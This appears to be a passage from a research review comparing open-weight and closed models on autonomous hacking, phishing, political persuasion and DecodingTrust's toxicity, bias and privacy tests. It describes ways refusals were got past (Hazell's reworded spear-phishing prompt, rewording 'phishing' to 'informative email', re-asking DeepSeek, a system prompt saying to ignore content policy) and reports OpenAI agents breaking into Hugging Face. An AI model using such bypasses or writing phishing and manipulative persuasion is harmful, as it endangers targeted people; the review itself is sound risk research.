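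The second study did include a comparison with two free security scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, neither of which found or exploited any of the 15 flaws. This answers only part of the objection, because the scanners could not be used on several of the flaws and, as Fang and colleagues acknowledged, were not designed to carry out attacks on their own.

Rohlf (2024) raised a more serious problem in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. GPT-4 might have looked up an attack and run it without working anything out. The agent could search the web, and Rohlf found working attacks on the public internet for 11 of the flaws, many only a few lines long. When he gave GPT-4 only the catalogue description of one of the flaws, it failed, because the description left out a detail that the published attacks included.

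Fang and colleagues had stressed that 11 of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and that GPT-4 exploited 9 of those 11. They gave the cutoff as November 6, 2023, which matches the name of the first GPT-4 Turbo snapshot, gpt-4-1106-preview, but Microsoft says that model's training data ended in April 2023. If they used that model, 13 of the flaws were new to it. Either way, the dates rule out memorised attacks on the later flaws, but the agent could still have found attacks by searching.

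Rohlf's criticism changes the description of what GPT-4 could do, but it matters less for the comparison between closed and open models. Finding a published attack, adapting it and making it work is useful to a criminal, even if it requires less skill than inventing one. GPT-4 could still do this, while the open models failed with the same tools and internet access.

Rohlf also complained that nobody could check the results, because Fang and colleagues had published neither their prompts nor their code. They had already partly addressed this in their second paper, where they wrote that OpenAI had asked them to withhold the prompts from the public and that they would share them on request. Rohlf thought publication would endanger nobody, since criminals probably had similar tools already. A later revision of *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), a separate study of models that attack Linux computers,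 also notes that Fang and colleagues did not disclose the background documents they gave their agents.

The group's next paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), addressed the objection about web searches more directly. The researchers tested agents on 14 flaws from after GPT-4's training, withheld the descriptions, and checked by hand that the agents did not look the flaws up. One agent explored the website and made a plan, while others specialised in particular kinds of attack. Together, the GPT-4 agents exploited 42 per cent of the flaws within five attempts, about twice as many as a single agent without a description. Given these precautions, the result is hard to explain by access to published attacks.

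Fourteen flaws is still a small set. *CVE-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark from the same group, has 40, all rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. At its launch in March 2025, agents exploited at most about one flaw in eight, according to results collected in *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents. By February 2026, OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 per cent. The rise may be partly inflated, because OpenAI used the first version of the benchmark, and auditors later found problems with how that version measured success.

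### Llama 3.1 and the end of the simple gap

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes the hacking tests that Meta ran on its Llama 3 models, including Llama 3.1-405B, before releasing that model in July 2024. The results varied by task.

In one test, models had to exploit flaws in very small programs written for the purpose. Llama 3.1-405B did better than every other model tested and beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22 or 23 per cent (the paper gives both figures). Three months after the second Illinois study, an open-weight model had overtaken a version of GPT-4 on at least one measure of attack skill. Wan and colleagues did not consider this a breakthrough, since real programs are much larger and each model had to answer a single prompt without tools.

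In 85 simulated ransomware attacks, Llama 3 models acting on their own controlled one computer and tried to break into another, a Windows machine with known flaws. The models were good at surveying the network and sometimes recognised a flaw, but every attempt to exploit one failed. Wan and colleagues judged the risk of autonomous attacks to be low. They acknowledged that they had not tried more advanced prompting, and that someone who fine-tuned the models or built a better agent around them might succeed.

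Meta also measured how much the model helped people. It recruited 62 of its employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half with technical jobs but no such expertise. Each person spent an hour on a simulated attack with only ordinary resources such as search engines, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Llama 3.1-405B. Wan and colleagues counted how many phases each person completed and how long each phase took.

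| Group | Phases completed with Llama | Time per phase with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more | 9 min 12 s less |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s less |

Neither difference in completion was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole attack in either hour. Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was marginal and inconsistent. As in the biology trials, participants' results varied so much that the study could have detected only a large effect.

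Everyone also worked without Llama first, so the novices may have improved in the second hour because they had practised. On the other hand, some participants ran short of time in the second hour, and some were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers, which would have made Llama look less useful. Meta could have balanced these effects by having half the participants start with the model. Because it didn't, the 22 per cent figure for novices could be too high or too low.

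The Illinois group later tried the same Llama model, Llama 3.1-405B, in its team of agents. Zhu and colleagues report that neither it nor Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B exploited any of the 14 flaws, on which GPT-4 Turbo scored 42 per cent. This result is harder to dismiss than the zero scores of early 2024, because Llama 3.1-405B roughly matched GPT-4 on general benchmarks. That general ability evidently did not guarantee equal skill at long attacks in which each step depends on the last.

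But the comparison does not show what the open models could have done if a user had altered them. Llama refused 31 per cent of the time, and a user with the weights could have removed those refusals. The open models also tended to repeat the same unsuccessful approach. Fine-tuning them on examples of successful attacks might have reduced this repetition, or shown that they lacked the skill. The first version of the paper used only GPT-4, so the group had built its agents around GPT-4 before adding the open models.

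### How AISI measured the lag in months

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, was the institute's first public comparison of this kind. AISI chose two open-weight models that seemed the most capable at hacking when they were released, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and tested them in two ways.

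The first was a set of 70 separate tasks in areas such as finding flaws, breaking encryption and working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI sorted the tasks by the experience a person would need:

- 18 for someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security
- 25 for someone with about one to three years in the field
- 19 for someone with three to ten years
- 8 for an expert with more than ten years

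Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI used the 70 of its 96 tasks for which it also had results for older models.

The second test used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. The main range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made 10 runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI recorded how many steps it completed.

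To turn the scores into months, AISI looked for a closed model that had performed about as well as the open one and counted the time between their release dates.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
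| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarised this as a lag of 4 to 7 months. That fits GLM-5.2, but DeepSeek's model did worse on the network than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not the best at hacking even then. In earlier internal tests, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap appears to have narrowed.

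The method is easy to follow but coarse, because it depends on when companies released their models. If GLM-5.2 had done slightly worse on the separate tasks, the closest match might have been Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6, and the lag would have risen from four months to seven. AISI found the same matches when it repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, which makes it less likely that they were a fluke.

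A second government body, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found in its own tests that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. It rated the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out two months before Opus 4.6, so GLM-5.2 was somewhat closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

### What AISI's tests leave out

AISI did little to draw out the open models' full ability and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly. The lag on tasks like these could therefore be shorter than four months for a determined user.

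The simulated networks have the opposite bias because they contain no human defenders, few of the tools companies use to stop intruders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that completes many steps in such a network might be caught early in a real one. This affects closed and open models alike, so it weakens conclusions about real attacks more than it weakens the comparison between the two kinds of model. AISI also trusted the network results less than those from the separate tasks because it had fewer networks, and it could not tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

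The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would make similar jumps. On the simulated network, the newer closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the attack, according to The Decoder, while GLM-5.2 usually stalled after about a third of the steps.

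Costs had also changed. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, and may do better that way if DeepSeek succeeds at least occasionally. Extra attempts don't help on the hardest steps, where it never succeeds.

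### Testing GLM-5.2 through its developer's service

In the 2024 studies, GPT-4 complied with requests to exploit vulnerabilities, which now looks unusual for a closed model. Fang and colleagues noted that OpenAI's API did not block their attacks, so GPT-4's scores came close to measuring its ability, at least in that setup. By 2026, some closed models refused so often that outsiders struggled to measure their abilities.

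The non-profit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service, where the company could have added filters. According to The Next Web, which relayed a report by TechCrunch, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks involving offensive hacking or dual-use biology. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

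SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 a few months behind both closed models in hacking and biology. The hacking comparison with Opus 4.7 must be based on incomplete results, so the AISI and CAISI estimates are better evidence of the lag. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals on these tasks is more informative, because it means the model's score through the service already included whatever a user would gain by turning off the safeguards.

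Other evaluators also met few obstacles. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, describes how the company ran the model's weights itself instead of using a developer's service. GLM-5.2 did best on short, well-defined tasks and less well on long attacks and open-ended research, much as it had in AISI's tests.

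People also use the same ability for defence. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thought this overstated, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

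### Why the date matters

In February 2024, Fang and colleagues wrote that all existing open-source models were incapable of autonomous hacking. This was accurate for the eight models they tested in one setup, but as a claim about open-weight models in general it was out of date within about two years at most. Anyone who relied on it to judge a later release would have badly underestimated the risk. Rohlf's April 2024 article, which called the danger of AI models for cybersecurity a false narrative, is also out of date because it was about the models of that spring.

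GPT-4's successes remain more relevant than Llama 3.1-405B's failure, because any open-weight model with at least the same skill can still exploit known flaws cheaply. Llama 3.1-405B exploited none of 14 flaws, but that result applies only to the Illinois group's setup, and only a new test could establish whether the model still fails.

AISI's figure also holds only for the models it tested. Its analysis appeared in July 2026, and by August Z.ai had a stronger model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai used the delay to test the model with vetted security partners, then published the weights under a licence that allows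 almost any use.

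## Experiments on phishing and persuasion

Writing a deceptive email or a political argument takes far less skill than breaking into a website, because the model only has to produce fluent, relevant text. Whether that text works depends on the reader, so most researchers in this field tested their models on people. Some included models small enough to run on a laptop.

### Hazell's unsent emails

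In a phishing email, the sender poses as someone trustworthy so that the recipient will reveal a password, open a harmful file or send money. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the email to one person, which used to take too much work to do for thousands of people. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, tested whether language models could do that work. He had GPT-4 write a short program that collected the Wikipedia page of every British member of parliament elected in 2019, and GPT-3.5 turned the pages into biographies. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then used the biographies to write emails to more than 600 members. In the examples he printed, a supposed constituent asks the member to read an attached report.

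OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to refuse a plain request for a spear-phishing email. Hazell got around this by asking the model what makes such emails effective and adding its answer to a prompt for an ordinary email.

Hazell measured the cost of the phishing emails and judged their quality himself. Each email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with more advanced models such as GPT-4, so the "fraction of a cent" in his abstract fits only the cheaper model. Anthropic's Claude could write 1,000 emails in under two hours for $10. Hazell had no background in cybersecurity, yet he needed only a few hours to design the prompt, gather the biographies and generate hundreds of emails. He found GPT-4's emails more specific than GPT-3.5's. One of them mentioned that the MP it targeted came from a trade union family.

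Hazell never sent the emails, so he inferred from their text that they could make criminals more effective. His study, one of the seven that Kapoor and colleagues scored for evidence of marginal risk, therefore could not show whether these emails would fool more people than ordinary phishing does.

He also briefly tried an open-weight model, a fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. Its email seemed about as good as GPT-3.5's, but its answers varied more and some were irrelevant. The comparison was one reader's impression, but it dates from early 2023, months before open models caught up with GPT-3.5 on general tests.

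### What people clicked on

For *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent phishing emails to 112 people recruited at and around Harvard, who had been told to expect marketing emails. They randomly split the participants into four groups and sent everyone an offer connected with Starbucks. The control group got an existing phishing email from the internet, and the second group got one written by GPT-4. The third group got an email the researchers wrote by hand using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a message credible and relevant to its target. For the fourth group, the researchers used the same rules to guide GPT-4.

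A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues automated much more of the process in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Of the 101 participants, 50 got either an ordinary phishing email or one written by experts. For each of the other 51, OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web and wrote a profile, which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used to write a personalized email. In 26 of these cases, the researchers could correct the profile or the email before the email went out. GPT-4 wrote none of the emails in this second experiment.

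| Email | 2023, everyone | 2023, active participants only | 2024, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing (control) | 19% | 28% | 12% |
| Written by a model | 30% | 44% | 54% |
| Written by human experts | 69% | 79% | 54% |
| Model with human help | 43% | 81% | 56% |

The 2023 study has two sets of click rates because only 77 people answered the follow-up emails, and some of the others may never have checked their inbox. Heiding and colleagues counted people as active if they had clicked or had answered the follow-up, so excluding inactive people could only raise the rates. It also removed the gap between GPT-4 with expert guidance and the handwritten email. The two matched among active participants, but among all participants GPT-4 did much worse, at 43 per cent against 69.

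GPT-4's unaided email may have been no better than ordinary phishing. With about 28 people in each group, the 11-point difference has a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −11 to +33 points. The email was also a weak test of the model, because it came from a short prompt, made everyone the same offer and did not name the university.

In 2024, Claude's emails did as well as the experts' email, but with only 25 people in each group, the true difference could easily be 20 points in either direction. The comparison was also uneven, because Claude wrote a separate email to each person while the experts sent their whole group one message about research jobs. Heiding and colleagues called the result a significant improvement on the previous year. Better models probably explain part of the improvement, but the bait, the prompts and the amount of research on each target had also changed.

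Both experiments measured clicks on a link, which led to a survey or an explanation of the study. They did not measure how many people would have given away a password or money. The estimates of criminal profit are calculated from the click rates. In the 2023 study, Heiding and colleagues valued an attacker's time at $100 an hour and worked out how much each successful attack would have to earn to cover it. For a campaign aimed at 112 people, the amount was $13.30 with the handwritten email, $4.40 with GPT-4 and expert guidance, and 25 cents with GPT-4 alone. Their 2024 estimate that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable was calculated in a similar way.

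### GPT-4 in a live debate

Persuasion trials measure changes of opinion and have usually been much larger. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people in the United States debate either another participant or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. An earlier version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), identifies the snapshot as gpt-4-0613. Participants argued for an assigned side on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half of the debates, one side received the opponent's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

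When GPT-4 had people's personal data, it raised the odds that they would end up closer to its position by 81 per cent (interval 26 to 161 per cent) compared with a human opponent. Without the data, the increase was 22 per cent and not statistically significant. Humans given personal data did no better than humans without it.

An increase in odds sounds larger than the corresponding change in the number of people. If 40 in 100 people would finish above a certain level of agreement after debating a human, the estimates imply that about 45 would after debating GPT-4, and about 55 if GPT-4 had their personal data. On the five-point scale, GPT-4 with personal data had an average advantage of 0.36 points over a human.

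Part of this advantage arose because participants in every other condition tended to move further towards the side they had been told to defend, while those who debated GPT-4 with personal data did not. Its effect was weaker, and not statistically significant, on topics about which people already held strong views. The human opponents were ordinary participants working under time limits, so the trial did not compare GPT-4 with skilled debaters.

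### GPT-4 and targeted messages

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested single messages instead of debates. They divided 8,587 people in the United States into four groups. The first group read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 had tailored to between one and nine of their characteristics. The second read a message written for a general audience, the third read a message tailored to characteristics they did not have, and the control group read nothing.

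The general message moved opinion by 6.2 percentage points compared with the control group, and the correctly tailored one moved it by 4.8. The difference was not significant, and giving GPT-4 more of a person's characteristics did not reliably help. On two of the four issues, sanctions against China and support for NATO, the tailored message did significantly worse than the general one. Messages tailored to the wrong person moved opinion by only 3.1 points, so GPT-4 was evidently using the personal data.

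Hackenburg and Margetts suggested three explanations. The best argument on an issue may be much the same for everyone. GPT-4 may inaccurately represent what particular groups believe. Or its training may have led it to reproduce a single typical view for each group, so that its tailored messages came across as stereotyped. They also could not rule out that OpenAI had changed GPT-4 while the experiment was running.

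### Why the two studies seemed to disagree

Salvi and colleagues originally concluded that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal data than without it, while Hackenburg and Margetts found no such benefit. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error that removed much of this disagreement. The corrected estimate is a 49 per cent increase in the odds, with an interval from −3 to +128 per cent, and is not significant. The 81 per cent advantage over humans still stands, but it combines the effect of personal data with GPT-4's general skill at arguing.

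The two estimates still point in opposite directions, but this could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in each of their four main conditions. The P-value that Hackenburg and Margetts report implies an interval from about 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better with personal data, so a small benefit is possible. The format could also matter, since a debater can respond to what the other person says, while the writer of a message has to guess how the reader will respond. Hackenburg and Margetts thought personal data might help more in a dialogue.

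Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) have since tested this on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Their studies of conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues included 76,977 adults in the UK. They supplied personal data in three ways. Doing so increased persuasion by less than half a point on average, and no method increased it by more than one point.

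| Study | Participants | Format | Effect of adding personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | One message | 1.4 points less persuasive; not significant |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | Ten-minute debate | Odds 49 per cent higher; not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | Conversation of about seven turns | 0.43 points more persuasive (interval 0.22 to 0.64) |

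Smaller studies found similar results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) tested political advertisements tailored to people's personalities, and according to Salvi and colleagues the tailoring made them slightly more persuasive. Personal data of the kind used in these studies therefore probably makes messages slightly more persuasive. Richer data might help more, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) stressed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that they had never concluded that personalisation could not work.

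### Small open models write persuasive messages

Open weights would matter less if persuasion required a very large model, because few people could run one privately. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, compared 24 models in a survey of 25,982 American adults. All the models were open-weight except GPT-4 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The researchers fine-tuned the open-weight models on the same instructions so that differences in training would not obscure the effect of size. Each participant outside the control group read one message, written by a person or one of the models, about one of ten policies.

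Larger models were more persuasive on average. In the main analysis, a model with ten times as many weights moved opinion by about 2.9 points more, but a curve that levels off for the largest models fitted the results better. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B and Meta's Llama-2-13B, with about 7 and 13 billion weights, were about as persuasive as the two closed models. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

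The models may have differed in persuasiveness mainly because some could not reliably do the task. Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether each message was readable, on the right topic and in favour of the right position. Models that often failed this check persuaded nobody, while GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had perfect scores. Once a model can reliably write a coherent argument for the right side, greater size seems to make a single message little more persuasive. Comparisons between individual models are less certain, because a few small models among the 24 might have done well by luck.

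### Whether extra training closes the gap

In the study of conversations, talking with GPT-4o moved opinion by 2.9 points more than reading a message it had written, an increase of 41 per cent. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the conversations' immediate effect remained a month later. Ten times as much training computation added about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equal in scale, differed by 3.5 points, so a developer's post-training can matter more than scale.

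Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to make models more persuasive. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, but this had no significant effect. Their other method used a second model, called a reward model, to choose replies. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 replies, the reward model predicted how much each would change the participant's mind, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

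The reward model added 2.3 points on average across the two Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B, which fits on a home computer, went from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a leading closed model that year.

But Llama relied on a reward model to do this, and that model was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, trained on 56,283 further conversations with people whose change of opinion Hackenburg and colleagues had measured. The gain came from having GPT-4o choose among Llama's replies, while fine-tuning Llama's own weights had barely helped. Running the whole system privately would require an open-weight reward model, and the experiment does not show how well one would work. Collecting tens of thousands of conversations is also beyond most individuals, though not beyond a government or a well-funded campaign.

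Llama had not caught up with the best closed models either. In a later experiment, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points. The reward model added less to closed models, about 0.6 points on average, possibly because their replies varied too little for selecting among them to help much.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which made models 27 per cent more persuasive than telling them only to be as persuasive as they could. They also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. Commercial developers have a reason to limit false claims because their customers want reliable answers, but someone who has a model's weights and cares only about persuasion does not.

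### Why refusals matter less here

For single political messages, Llama 2 13B was about as persuasive as GPT-4 Turbo, even though the much larger Llama 2 70B scores well below GPT-4 on general tests. Open-weight models can therefore easily reach similar ability at this task. The evidence on phishing is less direct, because Heiding and colleagues experimented with Llama 3.1 in 2024 but sent none of its emails. The emails they did send were short and simple, so an open-weight model could probably write them. Researching each target on the web requires reliable tool use, which most open-weight models lacked in early 2024 but the stronger ones have in 2026.

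The condition on safeguards also matters much less than in biology. ChatGPT refused to write a "phishing email" in 2023 but agreed to write an "informative email", and in 2024 most models complied when the researchers asked only for an "email". A phishing email can differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intention, so a developer could not block all such requests without also blocking ordinary marketing. Political persuasion is also a normal activity, and GPT-4 wrote the messages when Hackenburg and Margetts told it that it was a political persuasion expert and should try to pass for a human. Since closed models already do most of what an attacker would ask, removing the refusals from an open-weight model adds little.

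Stronger elicitation could improve these results. Salvi and colleagues used a very simple prompt and expected that better prompts, fine-tuning or psychological data would probably make GPT-4 more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts described their result for targeted messages as a lower bound. The successes in these studies therefore apply to open-weight models of similar skill, but the weak effect of personal data is not an upper limit on what someone could achieve by training a model to persuade.

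### Cost, monitoring and the inbox

Open weights save an attacker little money. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write an email by hand, which would cost $57 at $100 an hour. Automating this with closed models cost about four cents per email. Any capable model provides almost all of this saving, and running an open-weight one for free would save at most another four cents an email, which matters only to someone sending very large numbers of them.

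Monitoring is a more important difference. A provider can ban accounts and, as Hazell pointed out, help the police trace a criminal message to the user who produced it. OpenAI has confirmed that several governments used its models in covert influence operations. But a provider has to recognise misuse among many innocent requests for emails and arguments, and these experiments did not measure how often providers manage this. Each new open-weight release also removes less of the protection from monitoring than the one before, because criminals can keep using the older models they have already downloaded.

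Other obstacles, such as spam filters, are the same whichever model wrote the text. Heiding and colleagues sent their emails in batches of ten, in 2023 from an account with a long history of normal use. In 2024 several email programs blocked their first control messages, and they had to tone the text down repeatedly until it got through. Their click rates therefore come from a small, careful campaign. If filters stopped nine out of ten emails in a larger campaign, a 54 per cent click rate would fall to about 5 per cent.

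Models can help to build those filters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged all but ten of 363 phishing emails in the 2024 study. Llama 3.1-405B had written 50 of them, so Claude must have caught at least 40 of those. Claude raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A detector that wrongly flagged 15 per cent of normal mail would still flag none of the 18 about one time in 20.

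People who want to influence opinion have to find an audience. The participants in these trials had signed up for a paid study, and those in the conversation experiments stayed for seven turns on average, though they could leave after two. Voters who come across a chatbot online aren't being paid to start talking. If one person in 100 accepted an invitation to chat and moved by 9 points, the average shift across all 100 would be less than a tenth of a point. The chatbot may also be easy to recognise, as about three-quarters of the people who debated GPT-4 correctly guessed that their opponent was an AI.

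## DecodingTrust and the measurement of toxicity, bias and privacy

In the experiments on phishing and persuasion, someone set out to use a model against other people. A chatbot can also harm users who have no such intention, by insulting them, agreeing with a prejudice or giving away private details. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for these and other faults in eight areas:

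- toxicity: rude or hateful text
- stereotype bias: agreement with prejudiced statements
- adversarial robustness: mistakes caused by small, deliberate changes of wording
- out-of-distribution robustness: mistakes on unfamiliar styles or recent events
- robustness to adversarial demonstrations: mistakes caused by misleading worked examples in the prompt
- privacy: disclosure of personal details
- machine ethics: failure to recognise immoral actions
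- fairness: predictions that differ between groups, such as men and women

DecodingTrust used two dated snapshots, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 and gpt-4-0314, so that updates would not affect the results. In several areas it also varied the system prompt, an instruction that whoever sets up a chatbot gives it before the user types anything. The ordinary system prompt told the model only that it was a helpful assistant. A misleading one added that it could ignore OpenAI's content policy and should preferably be rude.

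### How the toxicity scores work

The toxicity test draws on RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of web snippets on which OpenAI reported a rate of 0.73 per cent for GPT-4. Wang and colleagues took 1,200 snippets known to provoke toxic text and 1,200 harmless ones, and had each model continue every snippet 25 times. Perspective API, an automatic detector of toxic language, scored each continuation from 0 to 1. If tᵢⱼ is the score of continuation j of snippet i, and N is the number of snippets, the two measures are:

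expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ tᵢⱼ

toxicity probability = (number of snippets for which maxⱼ tᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5) / N

Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both depend only on the most toxic of the 25 continuations for each snippet. If the highest scores for three snippets were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the expected maximum toxicity would be 0.5 and the toxicity probability would be one in three.

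| System prompt | Model | Expected maximum, provocative snippets | Expected maximum, harmless snippets | Probability, provocative snippets | Probability, harmless snippets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-3 (largest version) | 0.84 | 0.43 | 100% | 31% |
| Ordinary | GPT-3.5 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 32% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary | GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 31% | 0.3% |
| Misleading | GPT-3.5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 98% | 99% |
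| Misleading | GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 100% | 100% |

OpenAI did not train GPT-3, an older model, to follow instructions or avoid offence. Training GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to do so evidently made a large difference, but one hostile system prompt cancelled the effect.

The 31 per cent for GPT-4 is the share of snippets that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. If every snippet were equally risky, a toxicity rate of about 1.5 per cent per continuation would be enough to produce that figure, since 1 − (1 − 0.015)²⁵ ≈ 0.31. The rate would be much higher if a few snippets produced toxic text every time. The 31 per cent therefore can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.73 per cent, which was the share of all continuations that were toxic and came from a less provocative set of snippets.

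Wang and colleagues also gave each model a single toxicity grade out of 100, where higher is better. They averaged the expected maximum toxicity over both system prompts and four sets of prompts (the two above and two they generated with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), subtracted the average from 1 and multiplied the result by 100. GPT-4's published grade of 41 is far from its grade under either system prompt, which works out at about 76 with the ordinary one and 7 with the misleading one.

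### Why GPT-4 did worse under misleading instructions

With the ordinary system prompt, GPT-4 produced about as little toxic language as GPT-3.5, but with the misleading prompt it produced more. The same was true of stereotypes. Wang and colleagues combined 16 stereotypes, three wordings and 24 groups of people into 1,152 statements, and asked each model 25 times whether it agreed with each one.

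| System prompt | GPT-3.5 agreed | GPT-4 agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 1% |
| Permits offensive statements | 2% | 7% |
| Demands bias against the group in the statement | 36% | 60% |

Agreement with a stereotype is an imperfect sign of prejudice. GPT-4 agreed 35 per cent of the time that men have HIV and 17 per cent of the time that women do, but never that homosexuals do. Some men and women do have HIV, so GPT-4 may have interpreted those statements literally. The zero for homosexuals suggests that OpenAI had trained it to be careful about some groups and not others.

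Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 was easier to mislead than GPT-3.5 because it followed instructions more precisely. They did not test this directly, but their privacy results support it, since GPT-4 also followed a protective instruction more closely. When they told the models to protect personal details in a conversation, GPT-4 protected all 18 types, while GPT-3.5 disclosed several, including phone numbers and passwords. When they instead gave three examples of disclosure, both models disclosed every type.

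The results for moral judgement are less consistent. DecodingTrust tested the models on 200 descriptions of immoral actions. Under normal instructions, GPT-4 wrongly accepted 4 per cent of them and GPT-3.5 accepted 6 per cent. When told that every reaction could be considered "not wrong", GPT-4 accepted all of them and GPT-3.5 only 20 per cent. But when vaguely asked to answer "in a jailbreaking way", GPT-3.5 accepted 33 per cent and GPT-4 only 14 per cent. GPT-4 may therefore have been more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 mainly to instructions that stated clearly what to do.

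### Private details from the training data

A model can also disclose personal details that it memorised during training. DecodingTrust tested for this with about 3,300 names and email addresses from the Enron dataset, a published archive of the energy company's employee emails. It gave each model the text that came before an address in an email. GPT-3.5 completed at most 5.2 per cent of the addresses correctly, and GPT-4 at most 4.0 per cent.

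Both models gave far more correct email addresses when the prompt contained five other people's addresses from the same domain (the part after the @ sign). GPT-4 gave up to 48 per cent correctly. With examples from other domains, neither model reached 1 per cent. The researchers attributed the high figure to memorisation, but some correct answers may have been guesses, because a person's name and employer often suggest an address. The version of the dataset they used left out Enron's own addresses, which follow a standard pattern, but other organisations use patterns too.

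Wang and colleagues compared these results with earlier ones for GPT-Neo, an open-weight model whose training data included the Enron emails. With five examples in the same format, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo gave 37 per cent of the addresses, while GPT-4 gave 48 per cent. But when the prompt was a passage from an email, GPT-Neo disclosed more than either OpenAI model. Wang and colleagues thought this might be because the OpenAI models tended to decline incomplete text. If so, their low rates partly reflect refusals, which someone with access to a model's weights could remove.

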